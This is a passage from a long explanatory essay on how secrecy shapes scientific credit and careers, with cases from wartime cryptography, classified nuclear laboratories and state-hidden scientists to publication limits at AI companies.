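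It is harder to say how much the secrecy hurt Flowers's career. Stephanie Shirley, who worked under him as a junior at the Post Office, recalls in *Dame Stephanie Shirley's personal tribute to Tommy Flowers* that the staff vaguely sensed he had done something remarkable but did not know what. Crypto Museum says the lack of recognition did not help his career, although experience from his secret work helped him design an electronic telephone exchange in London.

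In SIGCIS's *Tommy Flowers*, a contributor to a mailing list for historians of computing doubts that secrecy kept Flowers out of the field. After the war, Flowers's group received a contract to build the ACE, a computer designed by Alan Turing, but gave it up to work on telephone exchanges. Flowers also seems to have helped with another computer, MOSAIC. The contributor suggests that Flowers, a telephone engineer, may simply have preferred to work on telephones. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that secrecy deprived him of a career in computing, but he still had to pursue his career without being able to mention his best work.

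Disclosure did not fully correct the record either. The IEEE Computer Society's profile of Flowers still says that Turing and others designed Colossus, and Hackaday's *Tommy Flowers* (2025) describes a recent *Guardian* article that set out to correct the same mistake. Merton's Matthew effect may explain why the mistake persists, since Turing is far more famous than Flowers. Tutte suffered less because he had moved to Canada and become a leading expert on graph theory, the mathematics of networks, long before the public learned about his codebreaking.

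ENIAC was a different kind of machine from Colossus. Colossus did one kind of counting for codebreakers, while ENIAC could handle many kinds of calculation. ENIAC's designers also began work in the same year as Flowers. The SIGCIS contributor complains that historians have "shoehorned" Colossus into the category of first computer. Still, both teams showed that a large electronic machine could calculate reliably, and the public learned this only from the ENIAC team.

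### The attack that IBM kept quiet

A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which uses eight tables called S-boxes to replace small groups of bits with others. The government published the tables but not IBM's reasons for choosing them. Many people suspected that the designers, who had taken advice from the NSA, had hidden a weakness in the tables.

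Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, gave the real reason 20 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). The designers knew of an attack that outsiders did not, which they called the "T attack", and they had chosen the tables to resist it. Publishing their reasons would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, they stayed silent to protect the American lead in cryptography.

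The attacker starts with two messages that differ in known places. DES mixes the secret key into each message by flipping the bits where the key has a 1. This flips the same bits in both messages, so they still differ in the same places. For example, the messages 1011 and 1101 differ in their two middle bits. Mixing in the key 0101 turns them into 1110 and 1000, which also differ in their two middle bits. So the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

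The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. In one table, 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs with a certain difference produce the same output difference. An attacker who follows the most likely changes through enough rounds, using huge numbers of message pairs, can work out the key. IBM's designers limited the danger by allowing no more than 8 of the 32 pairs in any table to produce the same output difference. This means a prediction succeeds at most a quarter of the time, and ten independent predictions all succeed at most about once in a million attempts.

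Public researchers came to the attack step by step. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a short version of another cipher by comparing two related messages. Shamir and Eli Biham, both at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, began investigating the method the same year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES but did not yet reveal the technique. Biham and Shamir then presented it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* as a new type of attack that could break eight-round DES within minutes on a personal computer.

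Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later attacked all 16 rounds of DES with about 160 trillion chosen messages. That is fewer steps than trying every key, but IBM's precautions had made the attack impractical, because an attacker would have to get the target's own machine to encrypt all of those messages.

Biham and Shamir kept the credit. Their name for the attack replaced IBM's, and Coppersmith adopted their terms and notation. He wrote to dispel the rumor that DES had a hidden weakness, and did not ask for priority. He listed ten of the people who developed DES but said only that "the IBM team" had known about the attack, so readers cannot tell who at IBM thought of it.

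Coppersmith had a stake in defending a cipher he had helped design, but his account can be checked. SolarSPELL, an educational library, notes that the cipher's tables resisted the attack far better than randomly chosen ones would have, and they had been public since the 1970s. Anyone could test them once Biham and Shamir had published. IBM had accidentally left dated public evidence of what it knew, while GCHQ had nothing comparable.

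### Laser guide stars

Moving air blurs the image in a telescope. Adaptive optics corrects the blur with a mirror that changes shape hundreds of times a second. To measure the blur, the system needs light from a bright star close to the object under study, and few objects have one. At visible wavelengths, natural stars allow a full correction over less than 1 percent of the sky, according to Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992). A laser can make an artificial star anywhere by lighting up the air several kilometers overhead, or a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometers up.

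The US military wanted to use the technique to photograph satellites and aim laser weapons. Julius Feinleib, who worked for a small optics company, proposed the lower type of artificial star in a classified document in 1981. The physicist Will Happer proposed the sodium type in 1982 at a meeting of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. Some people at the meeting regretted that they could not tell astronomers.

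Robert Fugate led the first successful test in 1983, at an Air Force base in New Mexico. In McCray's *Interview of Robert Fugate* (2000), he recalls that only ten or twelve people at the base knew about the experiments, and no more than about 200 in the country. He missed being able to try out his ideas on others.

In 1985 the French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie suggested the artificial star in an open journal, without knowing of the American work. Two years later Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner at the University of Illinois began experiments that the military had already done. Fugate and his colleagues saw that astronomers were catching up and argued for release, partly to spare taxpayers from paying for the same research twice. Claire Max, an astronomer and JASON member at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lobbied generals for two years. According to The Last Word on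 Nothing's *Faust, My Grandfather, & the Laser Guide Star* (2011), she grew so impatient that she and her colleagues built their own version, with a small telescope under a yellow tent.

The end of the Cold War helped, and the government declassified much of the work in May 1991. Fugate presented it that month to the American Astronomical Society in Seattle. Duffner's *Revolutionary Imaging* describes nearly 400 people crowding into the room to hear Fugate announce that the technique "works!" and to see a sharp image of a double star that had been invisible without it. Fugate told McCray he had been nervous because he did not know astronomers well and could not tell how they would receive his talk. The size of the crowd also overwhelmed him, since secrecy had kept him from discussing the subject with more than about 30 people at once. Thompson spoke next and, as Fugate remembers it, told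 the audience that he had never been scooped so badly and that perhaps he should just sit down.

This time the secret work overshadowed that of some of the public researchers. Foy and Labeyrie had published an idea and Thompson was still doing preliminary tests, but Fugate had a working system and pictures to prove it. Foy and Labeyrie still received credit. *Laser guide star adaptive optics*, a review that also describes Livermore's program, says that Happer proposed the concept in the classified literature in 1982 and that the French proposed it independently in the open literature in 1985.

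Others on the secret side had to ask for recognition. After *Physics Today* covered the release, David Sandler wrote to the magazine (*Adaptive Optics*, 1992) that it had left out one of the three experiments funded by the Defense Department, which his group in San Diego had done. *More history on laser guide star emission*, a 2016 letter in Laser Focus World, was a request to mention Everett and colleagues, who had developed suitable lasers in the 1980s. They had published papers at the time without saying what the lasers were for, so later readers had little reason to connect the papers with the guide star.

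### Two wartime secrets that kept their authors' names

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, finished a confidential report on the theory of encryption in September 1945. He proved that a cipher can be unbreakable, even by an enemy with unlimited computing power, if its key is random, the same length as the message and never reused. For example, if each letter moves along the alphabet by a random number of places, an intercepted Q is equally likely to stand for any of the 26 letters. Shannon published a revised version in 1949 as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, with a footnote that mentioned the wartime report.

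Shannon still got the credit after four years of secrecy. By then he was famous for his 1948 theory of communication, and nobody else had published the result. Vladimir Kotelnikov, a Soviet engineer, had reached a similar conclusion in a secret 1941 report. His government kept it classified for decades, and cryptographers named the theory after Shannon.

Abraham Wald had a similar experience with sequential analysis, a statistical method he developed at Columbia University in 1943 for testing military supplies. Inspectors traditionally decided in advance how many items to test, but Wald's method lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a batch of fuses is either 30 or 70 percent duds, and an inspector wants to be wrong no more than 5 percent of the time. Each dud multiplies the odds that the batch is bad by 7/3, and each good fuse multiplies them by 3/7. She can stop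 when one kind outnumbers the other by four, because (7/3)⁴ is about 30, which leaves roughly a 3 percent chance of error.

The military restricted Wald's report because the method saved so much testing. It lifted the restriction in 1945, and Wald published his work that year and a book in 1947. Statisticians still call the test by his name. Turing had used the same principle earlier in the war to attack the German navy's Enigma cipher, adding up small pieces of evidence until they were strong enough to act on. I. J. Good, who had worked with him, could not describe this publicly until the 1970s. The two men had much the same idea in secret within a few years of each other, and Wald, whose work stayed secret for two years, received the credit.

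### Comparing the cases

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Disclosure | Recognition for the secret side | Recognition for the public side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 1970–74 | 1976–77 | 1997, after 23 to 27 years | Royal Society fellowship for Cocks, 2015; NSA Hall of Honor, 2021 | Turing Awards for 2002 and 2015 |
| Large electronic computers | 1943 (Colossus) | 1946 (ENIAC) | 1975, after about 32 years | Honorary doctorate for Flowers, 1977; bronze bust, 2013 | Decades as inventors of the first electronic computer; an annual prize in Eckert and Mauchly's names |
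| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | 1994, after about 20 years | Acknowledgment of the team, with no individual discoverer | The accepted name of the attack and most of the citations |
| Laser guide stars | 1981–82 | 1985 | 1991, after 9 or 10 years | Shared credit for the idea; most of the credit for making it work | Shared credit for the idea |
| Shannon's theory of secrecy | 1945 | No earlier publication | 1949, after 4 years | Full credit | None |
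| Wald's sequential analysis | 1943 | No earlier publication | 1945, after 2 years | Full credit | None |

People who made secret discoveries got more credit when the secrecy was short than when it was long. But the long secrets were also the ones that other people rediscovered and published, so the table alone cannot show whether the length of the secrecy or the rediscovery reduced the credit. Separating the two causes would require a long secret that nobody rediscovered, or a short one that somebody did.

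Tutte's work on Tunny stayed secret for decades, but nobody repeated it in public, because the German machines went out of use and no outsider had a reason to study them. The full British report on the work became public only in 2000, two years before Tutte died. Secrecy delayed his credit, but no one else had a claim to it. The structural biologists studied by Hill and Stein had rivals but no long period of secrecy, and they lost only a modest share of their citations when a rival published shortly before them. Rediscovery therefore seems to decide who gets the credit, while the length of secrecy affects how likely rediscovery is and how firmly the public discoverer's name becomes established.

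Rediscovery can also shorten secrecy, although the effect depends on the people in charge. Fugate used Foy and Labeyrie's paper to argue for release, and he succeeded six years after it appeared. GCHQ waited until 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper to release its work. During that time the names Diffie–Hellman and RSA came into use in textbooks, companies and products, and people seldom rename a method once it is widely used.

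How much each side had achieved also mattered. Fugate arrived with a working telescope system, whereas GCHQ had made little use of its idea. In a paper of December 1977, Ellis reported that many people worried that "spoofing", in which an impostor sends a false message, might make non-secret encryption unusable. Diffie and Hellman had published a possible answer, the digital signature, the year before, which supports Ellis's remark to Diffie.

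Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published their idea for the laser in 1958. In 1959, the Pentagon classified a project to build one, based on a proposal by the physicist Gordon Gould. Hecht argues in *The First Time the Laser Was Classified* that this delayed both sides. The secrecy could not take credit from Schawlow and Townes, because their paper was already in print. Gould had a notebook that a notary had stamped in 1957. This dated evidence preserved part of his claim, and after a long legal fight he won important laser patents.

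Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding encryption weaknesses, and the researchers who found them are closer to Cocks's position than to Shannon's. Their secret may last for years, and other people have AI models and a strong reason to look for the same weaknesses. If an outsider publishes first, the attack will probably be known by the outsider's name unless the companies can produce dated records.

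### Discoveries that nobody has disclosed

All of these examples are secrets that somebody eventually revealed, so they may not be typical of secret discoveries. A public rediscovery removes much of the reason for secrecy and gives the secret discoverers credit to claim. An agency has less reason to release a result that no outsider has found.

Disclosed cases could overstate how often outsiders repeat secret discoveries. Suppose, using invented figures, that scientists make 100 secret discoveries and outsiders repeat 20 of them. If governments disclose half of the repeated discoveries and 5 percent of the others, the public learns of ten that were repeated and four that were not. It would then appear that outsiders repeat 71 percent of secret discoveries, when the real figure is 20 percent.

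The historian David Kahn may have come across one of the missing cases in the 1990s, when he asked the NSA to release documents on the origins of public-key cryptography. A staff member replied that he had spoken to "the guys who did this" and that they did not want to be interviewed. The NSA may have had its own early inventors, or the staff member may have meant something less dramatic. If those inventors existed, they received neither credit for the discovery nor late recognition in a Hall of Honor.

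This objection weakens any estimate of how often secret researchers lose credit, but it weakens the comparison between those who had a public rival and those who did not to a lesser degree. It may even mean that the known cases understate the loss of credit, since Ellis, Flowers and Happer are at least named in the histories.

### The case for crediting the person who published

Hellman compared discoveries to "gold nuggets that God left in the forest" and asked who could say that he deserved credit for stubbing his toe on one. But he quickly added that he had shared his with everyone. His point fits Merton's account, in which scientists receive credit in exchange for giving a discovery away. GCHQ's staff had not given theirs away, so businesses and private citizens could not use it to protect their messages.

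Secret work can still benefit the public. Banks and their customers relied on DES for years, and it withstood differential cryptanalysis because IBM's team had learned of the attack early. Those customers received much of the benefit of a discovery they had never heard of. Flowers's machine helped the Allies read German messages during the war. If usefulness earns credit, IBM's team and Flowers earned some before anyone could cite them.

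Hellman also argued that government researchers had accepted the bargain, and that they could draw on large budgets and a classified literature while he, Diffie and Merkle "were working in a vacuum". The argument about the bargain applies well to Williamson, who said much the same himself, but less well to people who took on a problem during a war, or to IBM employees who built a commercial product and then kept quiet after their company talked to the NSA. On the vacuum, Fugate's account suggests that secrecy also isolates the researchers inside, because they can consult only the few people on the approved list.

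A prize committee may reasonably care more about who made a discovery useful to others than about who made it first. A historian would still be wrong to write that Diffie and Hellman were the first to invent public-key cryptography. They were the first to publish it, but Ellis, Cocks and Williamson had already invented it in secret.

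## How do people in classified laboratories earn a reputation?

James Ellis and his colleagues at GCHQ waited more than 20 years for public credit, but some people with security clearances knew about their work for much of that time. Organizations that work in secret still have to decide whom to promote and whom to trust with a hard problem. Many have built closed versions of the journals, conferences and prizes of open science, through which a researcher can become famous among insiders while remaining unknown to everyone else.

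### A closed scientific community

After the Second World War, the US government continued its nuclear research in a group of national laboratories. These included Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists had designed the first atomic bombs, and from 1952 a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. In *Secret Science*, the historian Peter Westwick (2000) argued that scientists accepted secrecy there partly out of patriotism and partly as a practical adjustment to the Cold War. With their managers, they formed a "classified community" that had its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees.

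Westwick worked from historical records. His later book covers six laboratories from 1947 to 1974. In her review, *The National Labs*, Hoddeson (2004) pointed out that historians had generally neglected this part of American science in favor of universities and industry.

Secret publications let researchers claim a result in front of cleared readers, and members of the committees could take a good opinion of someone back to their own laboratories. For example, a Livermore physicist who impressed a committee's Los Alamos members might become known at Los Alamos without ever having worked there.

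Engineers who designed nuclear reactors also worked in a closed world, although many had nothing to do with bombs. Johnston (2011), in *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists*, compared them in the United States, Britain and Canada. Governments ran the advanced courses, and until 1960 the American reactor school at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, admitted only US citizens who had passed a security check. The first journals with details of atomic energy went to restricted audiences. A 1950 textbook on reactor theory had only 71 pages because most of the subject was still classified.

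Even people with clearances could not see everything. During the war, Du Pont, the chemical company that built the first large reactors, complained that it had to tell its engineers what to do without telling them why. Later, weapons scientists had to show a "need to know" to see top-secret information. Therefore, only cleared people whose jobs gave them a reason to read a researcher's work could admire it.

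### A secret journal with peer review

Secret journals have existed for decades. In 2013, US intelligence agencies created one for cybersecurity, the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, or JSCoRE. According to the journal's web page, NITRD's *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*, government researchers doing non-public work in the field had until then had no widely recognized, high-quality and secure place to publish. Outside experts review the papers, as at an open journal, and readers with security clearances can get the issues on classified networks. An early announcement, Science of Security Virtual Organization's *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*, lists recognition of individual contributions among the journal's aims.

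JSCoRE has one submission deadline a year, July 11. The editors consider later submissions for the following year's publication.

The journal does little for an author's reputation outside the government. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, the NSA released the tables of contents of the first three volumes in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, but blacked out many titles. One of the withheld titles, on obstacles to the agencies' use of internet-connected devices, had already appeared in a public report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. An author may be unable to list even the title of her paper when she applies for a university job, but a cleared colleague at another agency can read and judge the whole paper.

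### Standing among bomb designers

Hugh Gusterson, an English anthropologist, lived among nuclear weapons designers to study how they judge one another. He had been an antinuclear activist in San Francisco in the 1980s, until a debate with a Livermore scientist at a high school softened his views. He moved to Livermore in 1987, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, and stayed for two and a half years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997).

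In a 2008 radio interview with Helen Caldicott, a physician and antinuclear campaigner, Gusterson described sharing three houses with laboratory employees, going to church every Sunday and joining the laboratory's basketball and baseball teams. He also did fieldwork at Los Alamos. He could learn from this how designers talked about their work and their colleagues, but not whether their secret designs were any good.

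Until 1992 a designer's career centered on nuclear tests. Designers competed to propose changes to existing weapons, such as getting a larger explosion from less plutonium. Review committees chose a few of these ideas for testing. By the late 1980s the United States ran about 18 tests a year, at up to $50 million each. As a test approached, its designer might work 70 or 80 hours a week, and some slept on cots in their offices. Newcomers were apprenticed to experienced designers until they got a test of their own.

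For weapons designers, a nuclear test served some of the purposes of a publication. A designer had to win a competition to get one, and instruments recorded how the device performed. The chemists, engineers and machinists on the team also knew whose idea it had been. A crater usually formed in the Nevada desert within a few hours, and some designers liked to go back and look at theirs, but an outsider who saw it could not have told whose design had made it.

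Other weapons scientists doubted that their colleagues could tell good work from bad. The journalist Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990). In passages reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, a young Los Alamos designer complained that nobody reviewed his group's work, so even very poor work could go unnoticed. He thought his colleagues mistook 1955 physics for the state of the art because they met so few outside scientists.

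Both descriptions could be accurate. A test showed whether a finished device worked, but most proposals never reached testing, and a device could work even if its designer's understanding of the physics was outdated.

### When the people who remember retire

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which ended the old apprenticeship for weapons designers. Those who joined later could not earn a reputation in the same way, and fewer and fewer of their colleagues remembered how the older designers had earned theirs.

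*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) is a Sandia paper by an anthropologist who began six years of research at Los Alamos in 1997. It describes a senior engineer there who had covered his office with posters, T-shirts, hats, stickers, certificates and photographs from 20 years of tests. A colleague who had been to the test site could read the collection as a record of achievement, but a newcomer might see only souvenirs. The engineer worried that younger staff would not know how to carry out a test if asked. "I mean, how do you save a dying culture?" he said. Other staff jokingly called themselves relics and dinosaurs.

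Much of a nuclear weapons designer's skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned these skills, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", because anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work. Tacit skill is also hard to credit from a distance, since the people best placed to recognize it are those who have seen it used.

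The laboratories tried to replace tests with computer simulations and large experiments. They also held a competition to design a new warhead, partly to give younger designers practice. Livermore won, but Congress canceled the project. Gusterson (2005) compared three generations of designers with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which a burst of new ideas leads to routine work and then to another burst. The first two generations fit the pattern, but the third saw decline instead of another burst.

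*TRUTH is Generated HERE* gave a less gloomy account of the laboratories themselves. By 2006 many of the most experienced designers had left, but the weapons programs were "remarkably healthy" and nobody had openly challenged the reliability of the weapons. The laboratories had kept their reputation better than some of their older staff had, since several scientists felt that their knowledge was valued less than before.

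### Who designed the hydrogen bomb?

When researchers in a closed community disagree about who deserves credit, outsiders may be unable to settle the argument, as happened with the hydrogen bomb.

The physicist Edward Teller had worked on the hydrogen bomb for years without success. He mistakenly believed that compressing the fuel would not help, because everything in it would just happen faster. In early 1951 he discussed the problem with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam at Los Alamos, and in March their secret report described an arrangement that worked. Physicists still call it the Teller–Ulam configuration.

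Teller later played down Ulam's part. Richard Garwin, who turned the idea into a detailed design, told Zorpette (2024), in *How the Designer of the First Hydrogen Bomb Got the Gig*, "It was really all Edward Teller." But Garwin returned to Los Alamos only in May 1951, after Teller and Ulam had written their report, and he heard about their conversation from Teller. Garwin also said that Teller discovered his mistake when he wrote down what he and Ulam had talked about, so even by Garwin's account the conversation seems to have mattered.

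The report is still secret, but its title, "On Heterocatalytic Detonations I: Hydrodynamic Lenses and Radiation Mirrors", is public. Garwin read the title as a clue to who had proposed what. By his account, Ulam suggested the lenses and Teller preferred the mirrors. Historians would normally check such a claim against the text, but even the text might not be enough to settle it, because a joint report need not record which author had which idea.

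Garwin's own part took much longer to become widely known. He was 23 when Teller challenged him to devise an experiment that would convince the most skeptical physicists. Garwin thought he probably owed the chance to Enrico Fermi, his doctoral supervisor, who had told a lunch gathering at Los Alamos that Garwin was the only true genius he had met. Garwin was not there and learned of the remark only in 1981, so he may have received the most important assignment of his life because of a reputation he did not know he had.

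Garwin filed his design in the laboratory's classified report library in July 1951, and the United States tested the bomb on November 1, 1952. It exploded with nearly 1,000 times the force of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The New York Times' *A Scientist Fighting Nuclear Armageddon Hid a 50-Year Secret* (2025) describes how few people knew that Garwin had designed it. Even his family didn't know, because, as he later explained, he feared that talkative relatives might bring him to the attention of foreign intelligence agencies.

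In 1979, after a heart attack, Teller recorded his memories for a friend, the physicist George Keyworth, and said, "that first design was made by Dick Garwin". The Chicago Maroon quotes a similar statement from 1981. These remarks reached only specialists. In 1995 Richard Rhodes published *Dark Sun*, a 700-page history of the hydrogen bomb. According to The New York Times, the book attributed the design to a committee of older scientists and did not mention Garwin, but Zorpette says it gave him barely a page. Garwin became widely recognized only in April 2001, when the Times reported on a transcript of Teller's recording. His wife said that even people who had known him for a very long time were surprised.

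Secrecy rules explain only part of the delay in recognizing Garwin, since Teller had named him to specialists years earlier. Because the design was classified, historians depended on what participants chose to tell them, and Garwin did not correct the record. Garwin eventually got the credit through Teller's testimony, which also took some away from Ulam. Historians who accept both claims are relying on Teller, who had a personal stake in how the credit was divided.

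### Prizes for secret work

Secret agencies also give their own awards. In 1971 Garwin led a team that recommended a new kind of spy satellite, which would send pictures to Earth by radio instead of recording them on film. Couriers brought drafts of the report to the members, who had to read them and hand them back without keeping a copy. The CIA gave Garwin an award for this work in 1996, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the satellites, gave him another in 2000.

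These awards came 25 and 29 years after the report, when Garwin was about 68 and 72. The second award's citation praised him for helping Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, "understand the critical role" the satellites would play. An outsider reading it would learn that Garwin was a persuasive adviser but very little about his technical contribution.

The NSA's Hall of Honor admitted Ellis and his colleagues only after their work was public. An agency can give a prize much earlier if it keeps the ceremony secret, but then the winner may be unable to mention the prize to another employer.

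### When the state hides the name

The public knew Garwin as a physicist at IBM and later as a supporter of arms control, but few people knew that he had designed the hydrogen bomb. Other governments have hidden scientists' identities as well as their work.

Sergei Korolev directed the design of the rockets that launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human into space in 1961. The Soviet Union publicized these launches around the world but kept Korolev's name secret until he died in January 1966, when newspapers printed his obituary and he received a state funeral.

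Yu Min led theoretical work on China's first hydrogen bomb, which the country tested in 1967. The government kept his role secret until 1988. He received China's highest science prize in January 2015, at 88, and a national medal in 2019, a few months after his death.

A state can make a scientist famous overnight, which no journal can do. But the state chooses when to do so and what to tell the public, and colleagues who disagree may have no safe way to object. The state was also the only possible employer for Korolev and Yu, so even people who knew what they had done could not have made them a rival offer.

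China has apparently used false names in a project to build machines that make advanced computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which can etch the finest circuits. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) found that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of one by early 2025, although it had not yet made usable chips. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's technology.

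One veteran engineer received an identification card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to use those names at work. Two people who knew the project said, on condition of anonymity, that nobody outside was supposed to know what the engineers were building or even that they were there. Chinese officials did not respond to requests for comment.

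| Case | What the public knew | What stayed hidden | When the public learned who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin | His name, his open work and the 1952 test | His role in the design | 2001 |
| Korolev | The satellite and the human spaceflight | His name and role | 1966, after his death |
| Yu Min | The 1967 test | His role in the design | 1988 |
| Engineers in Shenzhen | Nothing until Reuters reported on the project in 2025 | The project, their names and their whereabouts | Most remain unnamed |

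The engineers kept the reputations they had brought with them, despite their aliases. Recruiters wanted them because of their years at ASML, and old colleagues could recognize them. But they will find it hard to use anything they achieved in Shenzhen to get another job. To compensate for such losses, China's recruitment drive for chip experts abroad paid new arrivals a signing bonus of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) and helped them buy a home. Many of the recruits had recently retired from ASML, and retirees have less need to build a résumé.

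Not everyone who joined the national drive became anonymous. Lin Nan, a former head of light source technology at ASML, moved to a research institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. The patents are public, so he can still build a reputation publicly, unlike others in the drive.

### Taking the reputation elsewhere

People who do secret work often describe it as rewarding. One weapons scientist told Gusterson that designing conventional weapons would be immoral, but that he was comfortable with nuclear weapons because he was convinced nobody would ever use them. Money was plentiful, especially in the United States. Alvin Weinberg, who later directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, recalled that reactor designers in the 1940s "were like children in a toy factory". Scientists could also have exceptional colleagues. Garwin shared an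 office with Fermi in his first year at Los Alamos.

Such colleagues can also help with open work. Garwin met the mathematician John Tukey in 1953 on a secret intelligence study. About ten years later, Tukey told him about a faster way to calculate the frequencies that make up a signal, and Garwin pressed an IBM programmer, James Cooley, to write the software. He then persuaded IBM to give the program away. The method is now called the Cooley–Tukey algorithm, and Garwin said he was prouder of his part in it than of anything else he did at IBM.

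Secret work is hard to leave. Scientists whom Rosenthal interviewed said they could not list classified projects on a public résumé, and that some academics refused to send them drafts of papers. One said, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." Gusterson found that weapons designers were also isolated at home. They could not tell their families what they were working on, and some wives called themselves "science widows".

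Employers sometimes made changing jobs even harder. Johnston reports that in the postwar years, workers who ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington state needed permission from their employer, General Electric, to apply for jobs at Du Pont's new plant in South Carolina. National laboratories made similar agreements to keep their senior scientists and engineers from being hired away. Merton's researchers could use an outside offer to ask for better terms, but these agreements limited which employers could make one.

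The law could also frighten people. An academic at the University of Chicago hesitated to take an engineering post at McMaster University in Canada because a colleague warned him that teaching there might count as revealing American atomic secrets. Administrators assured him he was safe as long as he did not pass on specific technical information from a secret project.

A reputation among cleared colleagues also depends on keeping one's clearance. When the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American program, suspended workers after an FBI investigation, some could not learn the charges against them or question the witnesses. People the laboratories turned away often found unclassified work at companies or universities, but they lost access to the colleagues who knew their abilities. Tighter security can also drive away scientists who could work elsewhere. Around 2000, participants in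 a workshop described by Harvard's Belfer Center worried that new rules at the Energy Department's laboratories were making it harder to recruit and keep leading scientists.

It is hard to say how often these obstacles ruined a career, because Gusterson and Rosenthal talked mainly to people who still worked at the laboratories. Neither could count those who had left and done well, or those who had refused to join. People who stay are more likely to think the work is worth it, but also more likely to feel trapped.

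At a conference in Geneva in 1955, governments released much of what they had kept secret about reactors. New journals, university courses and professional societies soon followed, and reactor engineers could show what they knew to a growing nuclear power industry. Governments made no such release about weapons design. A weapons designer's reputation could help them get a job at another weapons laboratory or an agency with cleared staff, but a university could not examine the designs behind it. An AI researcher who spends years on classified cryptanalysis would have the same difficulty.

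Garwin avoided this by never relying on secret work alone. He joined IBM a month after the 1952 test, also held a post at Columbia University, and received 47 patents while advising the government on the side. IBM had agreed not to ask what he did for the government. But he had earned his doctorate and Fermi's praise before he designed the bomb, and few young scientists can get such terms from an employer.

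## What does company secrecy do to AI researchers' careers?

Richard Garwin protected his reputation by keeping a public career at IBM alongside his secret one. Researchers at the large AI companies once had less need to do this, because their employers let them publish much as professors do. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built its reputation by publishing. In 2022 it produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to figures from the search startup Zeta Alpha, reported by Sifted. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. The combined laboratory has become more guarded about publishing, and some of its researchers think this has damaged their careers.

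### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) notes that authors also needed several approvals before publishing.

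According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, a summary of the same report, DeepMind managers blocked papers that revealed sensitive details of Gemini, Google's main AI model, or made it look worse than its competitors. They also stopped some papers about weaknesses in other companies' models, because publishing them might seem hostile. "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher," one unnamed scientist said. The rules directly led some researchers to leave. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

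In 2017 eight Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI used it to build GPT, which gave Google a commercial reason to be cautious about publishing. Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that one current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing that paper today. Researchers lose a publication whether a company withholds it to protect its business or to keep a dangerous method away from criminals.

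How much a six-month embargo hurts a researcher's career depends on whether a rival publishes the same result in the meantime. In the races to publish protein structures that Hill and Stein studied, researchers lost little recognition if they published shortly after a rival, but much more if they published long after. Delay may matter even more in AI, because people lose interest in a finding about a particular model once a newer one replaces it, whereas a protein's structure stays the same. If managers block a paper altogether, its author gets no recognition for it.

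The Financial Times's sources may have been unhappier than their colleagues, since contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. But Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can exploit AI models, had made a similar complaint under his own name a month earlier. He left DeepMind after seven years, and in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He said his publishing might look normal to outsiders, but only because he had forced papers through "regardless of what the rules say".

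A researcher with less standing might not have dared to do that. Carlini's publication list is therefore a misleading guide to what his employer allowed, and a junior colleague's shorter list might understate her ability.

### What other companies allow

Carlini went to Anthropic expecting to publish his security research. As he understood the company's approach, everyone should share safety findings, but Anthropic does not publish how it trains its best models or designs its products. He was about to start work there, so his account may have been hopeful, although he had spent more than 20 hours questioning its staff and wrote that nobody should trust a company completely. If he was right, two equally good Anthropic researchers could have very different public records because one works on safety and the other on training.

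Meta had been one of the most open companies. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that in 2025 it began to require an additional review before its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, could publish. Some members of the lab resented the change. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented anyone from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*.

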